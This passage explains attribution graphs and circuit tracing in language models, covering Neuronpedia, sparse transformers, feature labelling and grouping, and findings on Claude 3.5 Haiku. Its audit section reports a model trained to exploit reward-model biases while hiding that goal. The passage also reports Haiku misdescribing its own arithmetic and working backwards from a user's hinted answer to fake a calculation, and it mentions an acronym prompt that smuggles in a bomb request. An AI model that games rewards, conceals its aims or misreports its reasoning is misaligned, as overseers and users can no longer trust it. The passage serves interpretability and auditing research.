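On Neuronpedia, readers can also test a path without leaving the graph. Lin tested the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Suppressing the group of "Texas" features changed the answer from Austin to Albany, the capital of New York, and adding a "California" feature that was not in the graph changed it to Sacramento. Lin calls such results fairly strong evidence for the proposed path, but not proof.

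Anthropic published a simpler interface than the one its researchers used. The researchers' version had additional analysis panels in a grid that they could rearrange, which let them display dozens to thousands of features.

### Why a pruned graph is still hard to read

Ameisen and colleagues write that their graphs take considerable time and effort to understand, even with pruning and a good viewer. They give four reasons. The graphs are large even for fairly short prompts, the concepts of interest are usually spread over several features, each feature has many small inputs, and one feature often influences another through several paths of different lengths or even different signs.

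The number of paths is so large partly because edges can skip layers. Take a graph with one input token, one output and four layers of ten features. If edges ran only between neighbouring layers, there would be at most 320 edges and 10,000 paths from input to output. In a transformer, the residual stream carries a feature's output to all later layers, so there can be up to 681 edges and 14,641 paths. These paths range from one to five edges long, so counting steps does not give a clear order of events. A long edge also crosses the rows in between, where a reader can easily mistake it for an edge of a node it passes.

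Most of these paths are weak, so a reader who follows the strongest input at each step can wrongly think they have found the explanation. If the strongest input supplies 20% of each node's total and the path has three edges, the path accounts for only 0.8% of the output. The rest comes from paths that look less important individually. Ameisen and colleagues say this makes it difficult to summarise what caused a feature to activate. Grouping similar nodes helps, because many weak edges between two groups can add up to one strong one.

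Paths with opposite signs make even a very small graph hard to read. Suppose A adds 2 to the input of C directly. A also activates B, which has no other input, and B lowers the input of C by 1.5. Switching A off also switches B off, so the input of C falls by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. A reader who sees only the edge from A to C would expect it to fall by 2. Colour can mark an edge as positive or negative, but the reader still has to find both paths and add them up.

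Longer prompts make all of this worse. The number of active features grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens. A prompt of 64 tokens has about three times as many features as one of 20 tokens and ten times as many possible edges. When Neuronpedia added graphs for Qwen3 4B in August 2025, it limited prompts to 64 tokens, although Lin expected to raise the limit. For graphs longer than 16 tokens, the site introduced an "Expand" button that spaces out the tokens and lets readers scroll sideways. The extra space makes it easier to click on the right node, but fewer tokens fit on the screen, so a reader may have to scroll to see both ends of an edge. Lin described the button as a simple first step towards handling hundreds or thousands of tokens.

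A node in an attribution graph is a numbered feature, and readers learn very little from an edge between two features until someone has worked out what those features mean. Ameisen and colleagues find this easiest near the input, where features often respond to particular words, and near the output, where they promote particular words. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and interpreting them may require looking at the passages that activate them, the tokens they promote and the features they connect to. At two minutes per node, interpreting 300 nodes would take ten hours.

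For these reasons, Ameisen and colleagues say the accounts in their papers simplify what the graphs contain, and the graphs themselves capture only part of the model's computation. They hope better replacement models, pruning, abstractions and visual tools will reduce the problem.

### Proposals for making graphs easier to read

*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the method. By the time it was published in August 2025, several organisations had reproduced the method and users had made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Contributors to the review include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia.

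A graph can be made smaller by training the transcoder so that fewer features are active, or by pruning more heavily afterwards. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 transcoders with different numbers of active features, pruned the resulting graphs to different degrees, and compared replacement scores, the share of the output that a graph traces back to input tokens. A balance between the two methods worked best. They recommend training with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have and pruning the rest. For a final graph with 20 features per token, that would mean training a transcoder with 100 to 200.

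A smaller graph still records only a single run. Lindsey and colleagues compare attribution graphs to execution traces, which list the steps a program took on one input. A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To find the general procedure, researchers have to read many graphs and work out what they have in common, which multiplies the effort. The review suggests automatically merging graphs from several prompts.

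It also asks whether software could do other parts of the reading, such as grouping nodes, finding the main paths and testing them, and how well language models can interpret an attribution graph given suitable instructions. Other open questions are whether graphs for prompts with thousands of tokens would depend on few positions or many, and how to find the suppressive edges that kept a model from giving a different answer.

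Lindsey and colleagues also propose measuring how long researchers take to find a correct, tested explanation for a surprising behaviour, with and without particular tools. This would be a better test of a viewer than counting the nodes on the screen, because readers could misunderstand a drawing with 50 nodes more often than one with 200.

### Training models whose circuits are small

Another option is to change the model so that there is less to draw. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models that OpenAI trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few input and output connections, so training favors keeping each concept in one place.

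The models have an architecture similar to GPT-2's and were trained on Python code. After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. About a quarter of the activations may be non-zero at any time.

A node in these circuits is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight. A neuron that reads from one dimension and writes to another counts as three nodes and two edges. Unlike the edges of an attribution graph, these edges are part of the model and are the same for every prompt.

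Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it well enough with all other nodes fixed at their average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

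The smallest example that they draw in full has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the output of the first neuron to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the output of the second neuron to the last position, where it determines which mark the model writes.

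The drawing shows the residual stream as vertical lines under each token, one for each dimension that matters. Dashed lines separate the layers, and red and blue numbers give the positive and negative weights. A reader can follow every multiplication, which is impossible in an attribution graph with hundreds of nodes.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If this explanation is right, the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones, because the average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single opening bracket among 10. The model did make this mistake, and because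 the researchers predicted it before seeing it, it is better evidence that they understood the circuit than a tidy diagram would be. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

The bracket diagram is less complete than the one for quotation marks. It has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its components have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. They think this circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task to show which edges matter. They are more optimistic about tracing the quotation-mark circuit without examples, because its main parts have only 41 edges, of which the circuit uses 9.

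Small circuits also take time to interpret. The researchers chose three that looked simple for detailed study and spent about a day on each, which included removing unnecessary nodes by hand and checking their descriptions with interventions. The node counts are not directly comparable with those of attribution graphs, because a sparse circuit's node covers all positions, while an attribution graph counts the same feature at two positions as two nodes.

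The main disadvantage of sparse models is the amount of computation they need, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. More complicated behaviours would probably have very large circuits even in a sparse model.

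A use that might take less compute is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one and learn translations, called bridges, between the two models' activations at each layer. In a preliminary test, the researchers changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark after a string that opened with a double one. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These tests show that some signals correspond in the two models, but not that both use the same circuit.

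*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models it examined. But dense models already exist and take far less compute to run. Arora and colleagues found small neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B without retraining it, although the more complete circuits are still hard to read.

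## Labelling nodes and grouping them

Readers can't interpret an attribution graph until someone has labelled its features, and they usually need similar features grouped too. Researchers first did both mostly by hand, but newer methods automate much of the work.

### How a feature gets its label

To label a feature, researchers mainly look at the passages of text on which it was most active and at the output tokens it promotes or suppresses, which they find by applying the logit lens to the feature's decoder vector. Ameisen and colleagues also include passages on which the feature was only weakly active, because features often respond to several unrelated things at low activations.

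By convention, labels for features that promote a token start with "say". A "say Austin" feature raises the logit of "Austin" and is usually active just before the name, while an "Austin" feature is active on the name itself. Features in the middle layers often fit neither pattern.

A language model can write the labels from the same evidence. For each feature, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gave GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, five passages, the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, and the prompt used to make the graph. The model wrote a label of up to five words and a short explanation. In a later test, it matched a feature's evidence to the correct description out of ten 79.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

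A label can be accurate and still mislead. In the graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", GPT-5 mini labelled one feature "capital (economics)" because the feature's passages were about loans and markets. The label describes the feature well in general, but on this prompt the feature was probably active only because the word "capital" appears.

Short passages can also leave out the cause of an activation. *ADAG* traced the activations of 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. Promoted tokens have a similar limitation, because they show only a feature's direct effect at its own position. For more than half of the predictions, the first-layer neuron that contributed most was at an earlier position than the one where the model made the prediction.

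### Mistaking 6 + 9 for a sum ending in 5

Addition is a good test of labels because researchers can measure a feature's activation on every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activation across their 10,000 addition prompts on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. They found many mistakes in the labels they had written from ordinary text.

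For example, researchers had interpreted one feature as "sum ends in 5" because of what followed it in the passages, but it actually detected a number ending in 6 together with one ending in 9. A feature for sums ending in 5 would be active on 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts, including 2 + 3 and 7 + 8, while a feature for 6 and 9 would be active on at most 200.

The 6 + 9 feature recognises a combination of inputs and then activates features for the sum, so the old label would mislead a reader into thinking the model had found the last digit a step earlier than it did. Ameisen and colleagues also had trouble telling apart features for different rough magnitudes. They expect labels to be worse for subjects such as refusals, where there may be dozens of similar features and no grid to check the labels against. Even so, they found that imperfect labels were good enough to reveal significant structure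 in their graphs.

### Near-duplicate features

Graphs often contain several features with almost the same label. In the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation. All three have positive edges to the same later nodes, because only the word's initial D matters on this prompt.

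One cause is feature splitting, in which a transcoder divides a general concept among several narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features were also less general in larger transcoders. A smaller transcoder would therefore reduce the problem, but capture less of the model's computation.

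Splitting can also leave gaps in the general feature, a problem researchers call feature absorption. If New York and Los Angeles have their own features, a feature for US cities may stop responding to those two. A reader who sees no "US city" feature active on "New York" could wrongly conclude that the model hadn't represented New York as a US city.

Similar features also recur from layer to layer. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared SAE features in different layers in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* and found many "pass-through" features, which closely match a feature in the layer before. Cross-layer transcoders remove some of this repetition, but they still split a concept across several features.

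### Supernodes and the edges between them

To make a graph readable, researchers group similar nodes into supernodes, which they draw and treat as single nodes. They may group features that respond to similar text, promote similar tokens, or have similar edges, depending on what they want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a supernode to activate each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction.

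The features grouped into a supernode need to share only what matters on the prompt. The "Michael Jordan" supernode in the basketball graph includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. This grouping makes sense for that one graph, but the supernode's label describes the feature poorly elsewhere.

Grouped nodes need new edges. The edge from supernode S to supernode T is a weighted average over the nodes t in T:

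edge(S → T) = Σ ext(t) · A′(t, S) / Σ ext(t),

where A′(t, S) is the share of t's input that comes from all the nodes in S together, and ext(t) is the share that comes from outside T.

Suppose that S contains the three "Digital" features and T contains two features for "say a word starting with D". The first gets 50% of its input from S and none from its own group. The second gets 10% from S and 80% from the first, so only 20% of its input comes from outside T. The edge is

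(1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (1 + 0.2) = 0.43.

A plain average would be 0.3. The formula gives the second feature less weight because it mostly repeats what the first one passes on.

The grouping takes much longer than the calculation. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a LessWrong post, describes the usual process, in which researchers inspect many examples for each feature, group features by intuition, and revise the groups by trial and error. Patel and colleagues estimate that a fully annotated graph takes one to two researcher-hours. At that rate, 1,000 graphs would take one person roughly six months to a year of full-time work.

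Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate grouping by clustering features using their decoder vectors or the graph's adjacency matrix, but neither method produced all the groups they needed. Newer methods use other information about the features.

### Probe prompting

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group features by how they respond to prompts related to the original one, called probes. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five probes. For the Dallas prompt, one probe was "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Their program then records where each feature is most active on each probe.

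Probe prompts can help clarify what a feature represents when a single prompt leaves it unclear. One feature in layer 20 was active on "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt, so it could have been a feature for the word "is". On the probe prompts, it was also active on "the" and "as", and it was strongest on a "the" just before "capital city", so the program labelled it "say capital".

Fixed rules assign each feature to one of four roles:

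| Role | Typical behaviour on the probes |
|---|---|
| Dictionary | Most active on the same content word every time, such as "Texas" |
| Concept | Most active on a small family of related content words |
| Relationship | Active across much of the text without a clear peak |
| Say X | Most active on function words such as "is" or "the" next to the same content word, and not in the earliest layers |

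Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Because the rules are explicit, a researcher can see why a feature is in a group and change the rule. But Birardi and Paulo chose the thresholds by trying them on pilot graphs and didn't measure how much this choice affects the results. The method also relies on a list of 87 English function words and did not transfer well to French.

For the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, the method grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The resulting graph accounted for more of the computation than a human-made version, with a replacement score of 0.53 compared with 0.30. But the human-made version contained only 21 features, and a graph with about 22 times as many would be expected to explain more.

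Birardi and Paulo also tested the groups by intervention. They suppressed the features for one state, its capital or a city in it, and amplified the corresponding features for another state. If the labels are right, the model should switch to the second state's capital. With Texas as the second state, the model switched for 40 of the other 49 states when the Texas features came from the automatic method, and for 38 when they came from the human-made graph. The features to suppress came from the automatic method in both cases, so the comparison covers only the choice of features to amplify.

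Across all 2,450 pairs of states, the switch worked 72.8% of the time. Random features from the same layers almost never worked (0.7%), and features chosen only for their influence in the graph did little better (4.2%). The 72.8% is a best case, because the researchers tried several combinations of features and several strengths for each pair. The random control also got the best of several tries, so the large difference is still convincing. On other subjects, the success rate was 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters.

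### Clustering neurons by their attribution profiles

*ADAG* introduced a method in April 2026 that groups neurons instead of transcoder features. It describes each neuron on each prompt with an attribution profile of two lists of numbers. The input list shows how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output list shows how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely next token.

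To compare two neurons, the method calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists, a, and of their output lists, b. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two:

similarity = 2ab / (a + b).

If a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the similarity is 0.45, less than the ordinary average of 0.6. If b is −0.5, the similarity is 0, although the ordinary average would be 0.2. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions therefore tend to end up in different groups. For each pair of neurons, the method averages the similarity over all prompts where both are in the graph. It then applies spectral clustering, which divides the neurons so that few strong similarities connect different groups. The researchers choose the number of groups.

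With 64 groups for prompts about state capitals, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had opposite effects on every output token, compared with 10.3% of pairs under k-means, a standard clustering method. The groups were also much more even in size than the k-means groups. However, they were not clearly separate, scoring 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 that compares each neuron's similarity to its own group with its similarity to the nearest other group.

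Language models then write a description of each group's inputs and outputs. A model uses the description to predict the numbers in the group's profile, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real numbers. On eight groups that people had made for the Dallas prompt, a language model's descriptions scored 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while a human expert's scored 0.78 and 0.65. But the language model had an advantage, because its score for each group was the best of 20 attempts.

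For the Dallas prompt, switching off most groups had little effect on the top answers, but switching off a few changed them in the ways their labels suggested. Without the group "Dallas Texas", the probability of Austin fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and that of Oklahoma rose to 22.1%. Without "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas".

A second test used a prompt that sometimes gets the model to give dangerous advice about taking pills. The unmodified model gave harmful answers 28% of the time. Switching off the group "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, which fits its label. It also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%.

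Two other labels don't fit the results. Switching off "medication safety deflection" should have made harmful answers more common, but they fell to 0%. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" should have made them less common, but they rose to 56%. The clustering had found groups that clearly affect the answer, even though their labels gave the wrong idea of what they do.

### Grouping by a language model

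Patel and colleagues use a simpler method: they give the feature descriptions to GPT-5 mini and ask it to form the groups.

1. The model reads the descriptions of the 50 features with the most influence and groups the relevant ones.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns each to a group or leaves it out.
3. It merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

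It receives the prompt and the three most likely next tokens at every step. The whole process, including writing the descriptions, costs about 3 to 6 cents for a graph with around 80 features and 60 cents for one with around 585.

Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. They had a language model summarise each supernode and then gave the model two tests. It had to find the one feature out of ten that belonged to the supernode, and the five passages out of ten that activated the supernode's features.

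| Who made the groups | Features grouped | Groups | Finding the feature | Finding the passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, from the top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, from the top 100 features | 48.5 | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, from all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
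| Guessing | – | – | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups did much better than the human ones on the first test, but that test is biased towards them. It measures whether the features in a group have similar descriptions, and GPT-5 mini formed its groups by comparing descriptions. People may also group features by their edges, which the test doesn't measure. On the second test, which uses the original passages, the automatic and human groups did almost equally well.

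They also ran 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about other countries. The model has to identify the state or country before it can name the capital. The method found a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. It missed a relevant feature in two others, and in the last case the pruned graph contained no relevant feature.

GPT-5 mini can link Dallas to Texas without the descriptions, so it could have produced a "Texas" group even if they didn't support one. The researchers instructed it to take names only from the descriptions, and they also tested the groups by intervention. Switching a group off generally made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the group's activations made that answer more likely.

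The method depends on nodes that are easy to describe. When Patel and colleagues used the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, the share of nodes that GPT-5 mini placed in groups fell from 60.2% to 21.6%. On a prompt about the capital of the state containing Burlington, it found a "Vermont" group among the features but not among the neurons.

At about 5 cents per graph, the method was cheap enough for the researchers to also use it to search for interesting graphs. They annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, which would cost around $50. GPT-5.4, a larger model, rated every graph for signs such as hidden intermediate steps. The researchers used these ratings to select ten graphs to read, and considered two of them interesting.

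One graph was for the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continues with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active although the prompt doesn't mention water, and the model's full continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. It may instead just associate "North Fork" with rivers, and the graph alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The other graph, for a prompt about an Academy Award, had separate groups for several award categories, each matching a possible answer. Nobody read the other 990 graphs, so the search doesn't show how rare such cases are.

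### What a good score establishes

Patel and colleagues also tried the method on about 200 addition prompts. Earlier research has partly explained the mechanism for addition, in which one set of features works out the last digit while another estimates the size of the sum. The groups showed almost none of this mechanism. Of 1,885 groups, 65% were named after parts of the prompt, such as "plus sign", and 29% after numbers the model might output. Only 12, or under 1%, were named after a step in the calculation.

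Yet the groups scored well on a sample of 20 of these graphs. The model found the right feature 87% of the time and the right passages 70% of the time. A high score shows that the members of a group have something recognisable in common, but not that the transformer uses them as one unit. For example, features that respond to plus signs are easy to describe together, whatever each contributes to the sum. Birardi and Paulo cite a related finding by Heap and colleagues from 2025, that automatic interpretability scores for SAE features could be similar for a trained transformer and one with random weights.

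Interventions are a better test because they show whether a group affects the answer. But the researchers changed whole groups at once, and a group can have the expected effect even if its members do different things. Suppose one feature raises the logit of "Austin" by 3 and another lowers it by 1. Switching off both lowers the logit by 2, just as if each had raised it by 1. Some of the tests are also too easy to pass, such as checking that amplifying "say Austin" features produces "Austin". A stricter test would change the members one at a time and check whether they affect the same later nodes in the same direction.

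### What grouping discards

A supernode hides its members' layers and token positions, and the edges between them. If a group of "Texas" features spans layers 5 to 15, a reader can't see whether the model detected Texas once or strengthened the signal over several layers.

Grouping can also create cycles in a graph that had none. Suppose a Copenhagen feature in layer 3 activates a Denmark feature in layer 6, which activates another Copenhagen feature in layer 9. If the features are grouped by concept, the diagram has an arrow from Copenhagen to Denmark and another back. A reader can no longer tell which came first, and can follow the arrows in a loop even though the model never returns to an earlier layer.

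Broad labels also hide differences in function. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features in groups such as "harmful request" or "unknown entity" have specialised roles at different depths, as the addition features do. They did not measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to judge.

Groups made separately for each graph are also hard to compare. The "say during" groups for two prompts may share a name but few features, so the name alone doesn't show that the model used the same mechanism for both. *ADAG* partly avoids this by clustering neurons over a set of prompts, which keeps the groups the same across graphs. Ameisen and colleagues would prefer to solve the problem in training, with transcoders that learn general and specific features together, so that a reader could choose the level of detail.

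## What structure the graphs have shown

The best-known findings from attribution graphs are about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) labelled the model's features, grouped them into supernodes and proposed a mechanism for each prompt. They then changed the features' activations in the original model to see whether other supernodes and the output responded as they expected from the graph. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their cases therefore show that a structure can occur in a model, but they don't show how often it occurs.

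### A chain: Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku's graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", published in March 2025, contained two routes to the answer, Austin. One route identified the state as Texas and then identified its capital. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, the word "capital" activated features for saying a capital, and both groups fed into "say Austin" features. The other route was a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, which appeared as direct positive edges from "Dallas" features to Austin.

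When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, but "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and had little effect on "Texas". Without "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

They also made a graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and took the "California" features from it. Replacing the "Texas" features with these made the model answer "Sacramento". This is better evidence than suppression alone, because damaging a model can change its answer for many reasons but would rarely produce the right capital of another state. Replacements that weren't US states sometimes had to be stronger to work. Lin, and later Birardi and Paulo, made similar swaps in Gemma 2 2B, so the intermediate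 step isn't unique to Haiku. None of these experiments measures how much the chain contributes in a normal run compared with the shortcut.

### Parallel paths: 36 + 59

In the same month, Ameisen and colleagues published Haiku's graph for "calc: 36+59=". One path dealt with the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a "6 + 9" feature, which activated features for sums ending in 5. Other paths dealt with size, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The last digit and the approximate size are together enough to pick out 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

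Suppressing the features for the final 6 weakened the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size weakened the size path and did not affect the last digit. These results show that the two paths are largely separate, but not what the last-digit path computes when one of its inputs is missing. With the features for the 6 suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, which would fit adding 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But suppressing the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

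The "6 + 9" feature was also active in text with no plus sign. In one prompt, the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 plus the volume number. Lindsey and colleagues found five of the addition features in the graph for this prompt. Replacing "6 + 9" with "9 + 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The feature evidently does the same addition in citations as in written sums.

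When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. The graph for its answer to the sum in that conversation contained the same features as before and showed no carrying.

### Converging inputs: the letters of DAG

The acronym graph, also from March 2025, is for 18L rather than Haiku. The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", which is a single token for this model, so it has to combine three letters before it outputs any of them. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activated features for saying the right letter in the right place. Some of these letter features fed into features for saying "DA" followed by another letter, and later features promoted "DAG".

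Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of one word's features at a time, which weakened the features for that word's letter. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" features, as expected if the "DA" features combine the two.

The graph for a similar task in Haiku had a different structure. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that hides the word "bomb" in the initials of a phrase and asks how to make one. The features for the separate letters each raised the score of the output, but no later features combined them. Haiku wrote the word without first representing its meaning, which helps explain why it didn't refuse immediately. The graphs come from different models, prompts and transcoders, so it is hard to say which caused the difference.

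### Suppression: names the model knows

When Haiku was asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. In the graph, features that are active in any conversation with a user directly activated "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names activated them further. The model seems to decline to answer by default.

On the Michael Jordan prompt, features for the player activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing the same features on the Jordan prompt sometimes led Haiku to give uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

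Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt didn't make the model decline to answer, and the changes needed elsewhere were large compared with the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

The mechanism suggests a cause for some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a well-known one that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The familiar name alone may have activated these features.

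### Planning ahead: rhymes

Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It may have chosen "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), planning requires a representation of the future word to be active at an earlier position and to influence the words that lead up to it.

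Lindsey and colleagues reported evidence of both. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model ended the line with "habit". The "rabbit" features also appeared in the graph for the word "like", and suppressing them changed the middle of the line to suit the new ending. The researchers tried the intervention at each token, and it worked only at the newline. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated.

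Later studies tested open models:

| Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *What's the plan?* | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Evidence of implicit planning across this range |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Qwen3 | Changing rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters |
| *Where's the Plan?* | Qwen, Gemma and Llama | Information about the rhyme at the first line's last word and newline; the newline signal emerges in larger models |
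| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | No plan found at the newline |

These studies don't all test the same claim. *What's the plan?* (2026) counts a model as planning forward if it represents the target rhyme family at the end of the first line, whereas the features found in Haiku stood for particular words. A feature for the sound of "grab it" might be active on those words even if the model planned nothing, and changing it could still change the later rhyme.

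The words in between are therefore a better test. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 and those of a new rhyme by 7 while the model wrote a line. They then removed the line's last word and let the unmodified model finish it. The unmodified model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the earlier words often had not committed the line to the new ending.

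*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes trained on the model's activations. Probes at the newline are more informative than probes at the last word, because a newline has no sound of its own. A probe can show that information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the intervention with six open cross-layer transcoders. It had an effect at only one position, at or next to where the model had to produce the rhyme, and the effect was usually too small to change the text. When the word was injected at the newline, it became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same.

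Jacopin's search for features that promote rhyme words could have missed planning features, so he also replaced the entire vector at the newline, in every layer, with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The word to rhyme with was still in the prompt, and these small models may simply retrieve it when they produce the rhyme. Jacopin thinks his result limits where the Haiku finding applies but doesn't refute it. There is now reasonable evidence of rhyme planning in larger models, but the evidence that the newline holds a chosen word still comes mainly from Haiku.

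### Graphs in audits

Lindsey and colleagues also used graphs to examine a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Its training data described biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned to exploit these biases, including some it had never been rewarded for exploiting, and to avoid revealing that it did so.

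One feature represented the biases described in the training documents. It was active on all 100 short test prompts in chat format, but on only one without that format. In the graphs, this feature and related ones contributed to several odd habits, and suppressing these features made the habits less common. The probability that the model added a verse about its own poem fell from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, the share of answers that told the user to call the emergency services fell from 42% to 6%.

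The edges were most useful for explaining another habit, recommending chocolate as a soup ingredient. The bias features were active on this prompt too, so a list of active features would have suggested they were the main cause. In the graph, they promoted "chocolate" only weakly, less than ordinary recipe features did. Training seems to have built in this habit separately, although suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

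In a second check, on written reasoning, Haiku had to calculate five times a cosine that it couldn't work out, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The graph showed the model working backwards from the 4 and the 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. Suppressing the features for the 4, the 5 or the division made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers suggested other answers, the reasoning consistently ended at those.

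Both audits were easier than a search for an unknown problem, because the researchers had a good idea of what they would find. Lindsey and colleagues caution that the method could easily miss a dangerous mechanism, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### How small a subgraph reproduces the output

Researchers can also measure thousands of graphs automatically. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, May 2026) did this for ten open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia. Its information-flow graphs have a separate edge for each pair of positions in each head, which gives about 5 million edges for a 100-token prompt in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads.

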